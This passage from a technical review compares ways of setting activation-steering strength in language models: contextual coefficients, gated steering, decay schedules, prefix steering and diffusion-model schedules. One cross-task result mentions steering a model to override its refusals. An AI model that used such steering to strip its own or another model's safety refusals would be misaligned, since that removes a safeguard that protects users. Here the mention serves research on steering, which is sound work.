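| Solutions in C++ | 57.0 | 62.5 | +5.5 |
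| Following instructions | 87.8 | 90.8 | +3.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 | +1.5 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 95.0 | 94.5 | −0.5 |
| Ornate vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 | −4.8 |

With 200 answers per task, the differences in the last five rows could all be noise. So a fixed strength was good enough for sentiment and style, the tasks researchers most often use to demonstrate steering. The contextual method made its large gains on tasks where the right next step changes from token to token.

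Learning the coefficient beat grid search only when the coefficient could vary with the input. Hsu and colleagues also trained fixed coefficients on the same loss and data as the contextual rule. Averaged over the four models, one coefficient for the whole model scored about 44% and a separate one for each layer scored 49%, compared with 66% for grid search and 79% for the contextual rule. The learned fixed strengths did worse than grid search probably because the loss rewards matching particular answers, while the search rewards any correct answer.

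The fixed baseline could have been better tuned, though. The grid search used one coefficient for every layer, although activation lengths differ greatly between layers. Scaling the strength to activation length, or steering a single well-chosen layer, might have narrowed the gap. All the methods also steered every token, so the comparison leaves out simpler rules such as steering only the first few tokens.

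In the same study, Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering had no clear advantage over the fixed coefficient, winning five comparisons, tying one and losing six across four models and three kinds of steering direction. Hsu and colleagues point out that one global strength still scales all its gates and that it learns when to steer rather than how much. The tasks also gave it little room to improve because every test prompt needed steering, whereas much of its benefit in the toxicity study came from leaving ordinary text alone.

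### Why strength should depend on the input

Many inputs need no steering. If one request in twenty is harmful, a constant refusal vector also disturbs the nineteen harmless conversations. Inputs that do need steering need different amounts of it. In the earlier example, the answer to one question changed at α = 1 and the answer to another changed at α = 6, so any fixed α is too large for the first or too small for the second.

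Different parts of one response can also need steering in opposite directions. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return a structured record with a negative rewrite of a text, a positive rewrite and an exact copy. The contextual rule scored well on both rewrites and left the copy nearly perfect. None of the 40 fixed coefficients they tried did well on both rewrites, because one needed a negative coefficient and the other a positive one. Many of the coefficients large enough to change the sentiment also broke the record's format.

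A rule can leave harmless inputs alone using only a detector for the relevant content. Choosing the right strength for each remaining input also requires knowing how much the output for that input changes as steering gets stronger, which a classifier for toxicity or truthfulness doesn't measure. The case for gating out harmless inputs is therefore stronger than the case for finely adjusting the strength on the rest.

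### Gates that misfire

The toxicity gate correctly classified 76% to 80% of 600 held-out comments, depending on the model. It was less precise about single words. Within toxic posts, it gave a token that people had marked as toxic a higher value than an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time.

A gate's mistakes do less harm when the gate is graded, because general damage grows roughly with the square of the strength when the strength is small. Suppose harmful prompts need a strength of 2, and that strength does 4 units of damage to a harmless prompt. An on/off gate that wrongly fires on a fifth of harmless prompts does an average of 0.8 units of damage per harmless prompt. A graded gate that outputs 0.2 on every harmless prompt applies a strength of 0.4 and does 0.16 units of damage to each. If the graded gate outputs 0.8 on harmful prompts, raising the multiplier from 2 to 2.5 restores their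 strength to 2 and increases the damage to each harmless prompt to only 0.25 units.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also found that as they added more noise to the gate's training activations, its results approached those of ungated steering at about half the strength. This happens because an uninformative classifier outputs about 0.5 for every input. The result is reassuring about uncertain gates, but it doesn't cover a gate that is confidently wrong on an unfamiliar kind of input, which could apply full strength to harmless text or none to harmful text.

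### Rules trained on very little data

The contextual rule did well on new prompts for the same tasks, despite a high risk of overfitting. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 131,104 parameters and was trained on ten examples. When Hsu and colleagues repeated the training, its average accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.6 points. Training on 450 examples instead of ten raised the average by 2 to 3 points in the three larger models and by 11 in the smallest. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues guard against overfitting by giving each classifier only the five main directions of variation, though this made little difference on the toxicity data.

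Prompts from other tasks are a harder test. Hsu and colleagues steered each of the four models towards three of the tasks and measured accuracy on all eleven. The contextual rule did less average damage than the fixed coefficient in seven of the twelve cases and more in five, and some of its failures were severe:

- Steering Llama 3.1 70B to refuse toxic requests lowered its MMLU accuracy by 88 points, compared with 6 for the fixed coefficient.
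- Steering Llama 3.1 8B to override refusals lowered its GSM8K accuracy by 82 points, compared with 2.

The contextual rule also steered more strongly towards the target, but in the 70B case its advantage there was only four points.

The likely cause is that all the training examples call for the target behaviour, so nothing in the loss rewards a coefficient near zero on other inputs. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues had the same problem when they trained their gate together with the steering map. The gate rose to nearly 1 for every input until they added a penalty for changing the activations of neutral examples. A similar penalty might well fix the contextual rule. Without one, a rule that depends on the input can be less selective than a fixed strength.

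### The multiplier that remains

Most of these rules still have a global number to tune. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues often needed a λ above 1, even with LinEAS, where 1 is supposed to mean a full shift to the desired behaviour. The gate acts on individual tokens, but they built the steering map from averages over whole sentences, which dilute the toxic words. In Gemma 2 2B, the toxic and non-toxic tokens were 2.84 times as far apart as the sentence averages, so they suggest a λ of about 2.84 for that model.

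A multiplier on a gated push needs less careful tuning than a plain α, because setting it too high does less harm to inputs where the gate is nearly closed. Contextual steering has no multiplier, but it does have a learning rate and a stopping rule. Tuning it took one to four minutes per task, compared with 35 minutes to three hours for the grid search. Much of the time saved comes from training on given answers instead of generating new ones at every strength.

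### Inputs whose response is hard to predict

Under the cylindrical hypothesis, it may be impossible to predict how steering will affect the model's output on some prompts. If so, a learned rule that assigns different strengths to prompts that all need steering might be fitting noise.

These rules use the current activation, which the proof behind the hypothesis doesn't cover, and contextual steering also learns from the output. Contextual steering outperforms fixed coefficients trained on the same loss, so the activation contains useful information. That information may not be about sensitivity, since the experiments with random directions suggest that the coefficients encode part of the task. A direct test would sweep strengths on each prompt and check whether the rule gives larger coefficients to the prompts that need them. The result wouldn't affect gating, because deciding which inputs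 to leave alone doesn't require predicting how the others will respond to steering.

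## Changing the strength during generation

Contextual steering recomputes its strength at every token, but perhaps most tokens don't need steering. Each new token depends on the text before it, so a model that has written "Sorry, I cannot" will probably keep refusing without further steering. Steering after that point may do damage and add little effect.

### Schedules that depend only on time

A schedule sets the strength based on how many tokens have passed since steering began. Let t = 0 be the last token of the prompt, whose activation determines the first token of the answer, and let α₀ be the starting strength. The table uses α₀ = 1, K = 512, τ = 128, ω = 0.5, n = 3 and k = 5.

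| Schedule | Strength at token t | t = 10 | t = 100 | Sum over 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | α₀ | 1 | 1 | 512 |
| Linear decay | α₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 257 |
| Exponential decay | α₀ · e^(−t/τ) | 0.92 | 0.46 | 126 |
| Power-law decay | α₀ / (1 + ωt)ⁿ | 0.005 | <0.001 | 1.6 |
| Prefix only | α₀ while t < k, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With these settings, the power-law schedule is closer to a one-token push than to the exponential schedule, although both count as decay.

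*Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) compares several schedules for steering the language, safety and formality of Mistral 7B's output by adding vectors to every attention head. Steering only the first step almost never changed the language. Asked in English for two types of desert biome, the model began with the Italian "Due" ("two") but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". First-step steering scored well only for safe and formal answers, which the model tends to give anyway.

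Constant steering changed the language, but at α = 4 it produced nonsense made of Italian words. Linear decay kept most of the effect and had lower perplexity at the same starting strength. High strengths still hurt fluency when the target was safety or formality, so each property needed its own setting.

### Measuring what a full push would change

Scalena and colleagues therefore proposed Dynamic Activation Composition, which sets the strength at each step by how much a full push would change the next token:

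1. Calculate the next-token probabilities without steering and with a push of α = 2.
2. From each version, take the likeliest tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 0.5, and merge the two lists.
3. Rescale both sets of probabilities so that they sum to 1 over the merged list. Call them p and p′.
4. Steer with α_t = min(Σ p ln(p/p′), 2).

The sum in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose the unsteered model gives "Two" a probability of 0.9 and "Due" 0.1, and a full push reverses them. The divergence, and therefore the strength, is 1.76. A few Italian words later, the model may give more than half its probability to the same next word with or without the push. The merged list then contains only that word, and the strength is exactly zero.

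When Scalena and colleagues steered language together with unsafe or informal content, this rule gave the best balance of control and fluency in most cases. The strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens, and language steering weakened once the model had written a few complete words in the new language. Scalena and colleagues suggest that linear decay still makes the steering too strong in the middle of a response.

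A small divergence can mean either that the text already has the property or that the vector has little influence at that token, and the rule reduces the strength in both cases. There is also no theoretical reason why a divergence of 1.76 should give a strength of 1.76, so the rule contains an implicit choice of scale. It also requires extra runs of the model at every token.

### A fast decay for reasoning

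In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) used power-law decay to get Gemma 2 models to reason step by step. Constant steering with a sparse autoencoder feature could make the model repeat "Since" indefinitely. Xie instead started at a strength of about 400 to 600, reduced it quickly, and rescaled each steered activation to its original length. With a starting strength of 400 and decay parameters ω = 0.5 and n = 3, the strength falls to 119 at the second step, 50 at the third and below 2 at the eleventh.

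The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems, counting an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Decaying feature steering | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| Starting the answer with one trigger word | 18.4% | 51.6% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

The trigger word was "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one. A single word worked almost as well as steering, so steering may mainly have changed how the answer began.

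Slower decay (n = 1 or 2) gave worse results. The best exponent was 3 on GSM8K and 4 on SVAMP, another set of problems. The best scores in this comparison exactly match the main results for the 9B model, so Xie appears to have chosen the exponent on the same questions used to report accuracy. This would somewhat inflate the results.

### Pushing harder when the model is uncertain

A long chain of reasoning can go wrong well after it begins. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang et al., 2026) therefore allows steering at the start of every reasoning step, but only if the model is uncertain how to continue. The method measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly across many tokens.

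If the entropy is above the 80th percentile for a set of calibration problems, they steer the whole of the next step with

α = 0.5 + 0.5 · (F − 0.8) / 0.2

where F is the entropy's percentile as a fraction. At the 80th percentile the strength is 0.5, at the 90th it is 0.75, and at the maximum it is 1. Below the 80th percentile there is no steering. The vectors have length one and come from comparing reasoning steps that made progress with steps that didn't, as judged by another language model. The method matches the current activation to one of several groups and picks one of that group's vectors at random.

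On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the method raised the share of problems Qwen3 4B solved at least once in four attempts from 70.0% to 83.3%. That is only four more problems out of 30, but the method also beat all five alternatives on average across six mathematics benchmarks, in models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

These gains are weak evidence for the strength rule itself. Replacing the entropy-based strength lowered the average score, but failing to match the vector to the current activation lowered it most. High entropy is a good reason to intervene, but not necessarily to intervene more strongly, because a small push can change which token the model picks when several are almost equally likely.

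### Prefix Steering

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested the simplest schedule, which they call Prefix Steering. It steers the last prompt token and perhaps a few more, then stops. The idea came from prompting, where an instruction at the start can affect the whole response.

They show that steering one token can imitate an added prompt token in a single attention head. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, one for each token. Suppose the last prompt token has a weight of 2 and an extra instruction token would have a weight of 1. If steering raises the last token's weight to 3 and changes its value vector to two thirds of the original plus one third of the instruction token's, the head's output is the same as with the extra token. Under a mild condition, such a change always exists if all other activations stay fixed. The same change may not work for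 several heads at once, so the result motivates the method but does not prove that it works in a full model.

Zhu and Zhu tested different steering durations on OLMo 3 7B with a refusal vector. They measured safe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and capability on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each duration, they tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the activation vectors. Using 50 tuning examples, they chose the strength that produced the most safe responses while preserving at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. Steering only a short prefix kept most of the safety gained by steering every token and preserved more capability.

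Under this rule, a model that starts at 50% on MMLU-Pro is allowed to fall to 40%, which is a large drop. The strengths in the search are also ten times apart, so if constant steering works best at 0.3, every available value is either too weak or too strong.

Zhu and Zhu ran their main experiments on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, ending a mathematics solution with a boxed answer, and ending one with a plain-text answer. They tested prefixes of one and five tokens, both with ordinary addition and with COAST, a method that rotates activations to a chosen angle.

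Steering only a short prefix often kept much of the effect of steering every token and preserved capability better, although steering every token gave stronger control in some cases. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers. Steering did better on safety and on plain-text answers, the latter perhaps because models tend to box mathematical answers even when told not to.

The formatting tasks are the most striking because the format appears only after the model has worked through the problem. But the steering vectors for these tasks are the average change that a formatting instruction causes at the last prompt token, so adding one back at that token may largely restore the missing instruction. All the vectors came from that position, which gives one-token steering an advantage over methods that also apply them to later tokens.

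On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also compared prefix steering with constant steering, linear and exponential decay, Dynamic Activation Composition, and the probe-based rule from Adaptive Activation Steering. Steering one token generally preserved the most capability, while steering five gave more control with some loss of capability. Several other methods achieved more control on some tasks, but none consistently beat short prefixes on both control and capability.

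This comparison doesn't rule out a well-tuned decay. The exponential schedule used τ = 128, so 37% of the strength remained after 128 tokens, whereas Xie's schedule had almost finished decaying after ten. The two adaptive rules kept the constants from their original papers, which had used other models and vectors.

### Trading positions for strength

A stronger push at one token can partly replace weaker pushes at many. Zhu and Zhu derive the exchange rate from attention. If a head gives token i a share a_i of its attention, adding αs to that token changes the head's output in proportion to αa_i. To match a push of α at a set of tokens by steering only token j, the strength has to be

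α′ = α · (sum of the shares of all tokens in the set) / a_j

Suppose three tokens receive 10%, 5% and 5% of the attention and each gets a push of 0.5. To match the total attention-weighted push, the first token alone would need a push of 0.5 × 20/10 = 1, and the second alone would need 0.5 × 20/5 = 2. If the tokens received equal attention, the push on a single token would be 0.5 multiplied by the number of tokens.

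The formula assumes that the push doesn't change the attention shares. The possible error grows with how much the steering direction affects attention scores and with the size of the pushes. On 100 HarmBench examples, Zhu and Zhu compared steering one token with steering 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1. The formula's predicted strength gave the closest average match of the strengths they tried.

They still chose strengths by search, because matching the effect of constant steering could also reproduce its damage. The shares also differ between heads and change as the text grows. The formula also leaves out normalisation, which limits how much a single token can contribute, however strongly it is steered. Gao and colleagues found that, within that limit, one token can tolerate much stronger steering than a whole prompt can.

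### What carries the effect forward

Zhu and Zhu leave open how a brief push keeps working after it ends. The model stores keys and values computed from the steered activation, and later tokens may keep attending to them throughout the response. Alternatively, the push may change the first words, and the model then continues in keeping with them.

Xie's results with trigger words support the second explanation, at least for reasoning, since one ordinary word had almost the same effect as steering. The formatting results fit the first explanation somewhat better, because a long calculation may contain no hint of how the answer should be formatted. Both mechanisms may contribute, to degrees that depend on the task.

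An experiment could test whether the written words or the stored keys and values sustain the behaviour after a brief push. It would keep the words but replace the keys and values with those an unsteered model computes from the same text. If the behaviour continues, the words are enough to sustain it, and the push only has to be strong enough to change the opening. If the effect depends on the stored keys and values, a stronger push might last longer.

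### When attributes settle in diffusion language models

A discrete diffusion language model starts from masked or scrambled text and refines every position over many steps, so the first words have no special role, but steering can still work best at a particular time. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tracked sparse autoencoder features for topic, sentiment and style in four such models. In MDLM, which has 124 million parameters, the topic features reached half their total growth after 2% of the process and the sentiment features after 23%. In DREAM, which has 7 billion parameters, all the growth came in the last quarter of the process.

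Their schedule divides generation into blocks and sets the strength in each block in proportion to how much the attribute's features normally grow there. If 70% of the growth in topic features happens in the first block and 7% in the second, the strength in the second block is a tenth of that in the first.

A simple model shows why changing the strength during generation should help. In this model, a strength of α_t at step t adds s_tα_t to the effect and does ½c_tα_t² of damage. The least damaging way to reach a given effect is to make α_t proportional to s_t/c_t. For example, with two steps where s is 3 and 1 and c is 1 for both, a constant strength of 2.5 gives an effect of 10 and does 6.25 units of damage. Strengths of 3 and 1 give the same effect and do 5 units. If s_t/c_t were the same at every step, a constant strength would be best.

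The next table gives averages for steering one attribute at a time. Control is a classifier's confidence that the attribute is present.

| | Control, constant | Control, scheduled | Perplexity, constant | Perplexity, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 86.3 | 59.7 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 83.8 | 48.9 |
| DREAM | 99.5% | 98.8% | 35.8 | 20.8 |

The schedule clearly helped MDLM and DREAM here, while SEDD's text was more fluent but less well controlled. In comparisons at equal control, the schedule gave better quality 82% of the time. It had no advantage for DREAM when Zhou and colleagues steered several attributes at once. However, it made the overall strength easier to choose. Using one α for all seven combinations of attributes lowered control by at most 1.2 points on average in any model, compared with up to 9.2 points for constant steering.

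Attributes also differ in how strongly they respond to steering. Zhou and colleagues sweep the strength for each attribute to find the smallest value that reaches a set level of control. They then multiply the common strength by that value divided by the largest such value across attributes. If the smallest value is 4 for topic and 10 for sentiment, they steer topic at 0.4 times the common strength and sentiment at the full common strength.

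Adding this calibration to the schedule improved both control and perplexity in MDLM, and lowered DREAM's perplexity by 26.8 with almost no change in control. But it reduced control by more than ten points in SEDD and the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA.

### Where a brief push should fail

Steering briefly at the start of a response should work best when an early choice settles the rest, as it often does with a refusal. It should work less well when a requirement recurs throughout a long text. For example, a report that must give a source for every figure may have hundreds of tokens between one figure and the next. A steered token that received 10% of a head's attention at the start might receive only 0.1% later in the report, so its direct contribution to the head's output would be a hundred times smaller.

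After a brief push at the start, the text already generated can sometimes sustain a property without further steering. A page of lower-case writing is a strong cue to continue in lower case, but a requirement that rarely applies leaves few cues in the text. Scalena and colleagues' Italian example shows that even a constant property can fail if the opening is ambiguous. The effect of a brief push may also not last if the conversation changes later, such as when a user objects to the answer. Nor can a brief push meet requirements that call for opposite pushes in different parts of one response, like the positive and negative rewrites that Hsu and colleagues requested.

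Zhu and Zhu didn't test longer texts or tasks that need control at several stages, which they name as open problems. They limited the safety, sentiment and politeness responses to 512 tokens, and each mathematics solution had a single formatting requirement at the end.

Steering again at the start of each paragraph or turn would be a simple compromise between steering once and steering constantly. Dynamic Activation Composition could adjust the strength without a fixed schedule. If the text drifted back into English, steering at full strength towards Italian would again change the likely next words, so the method would increase the strength.
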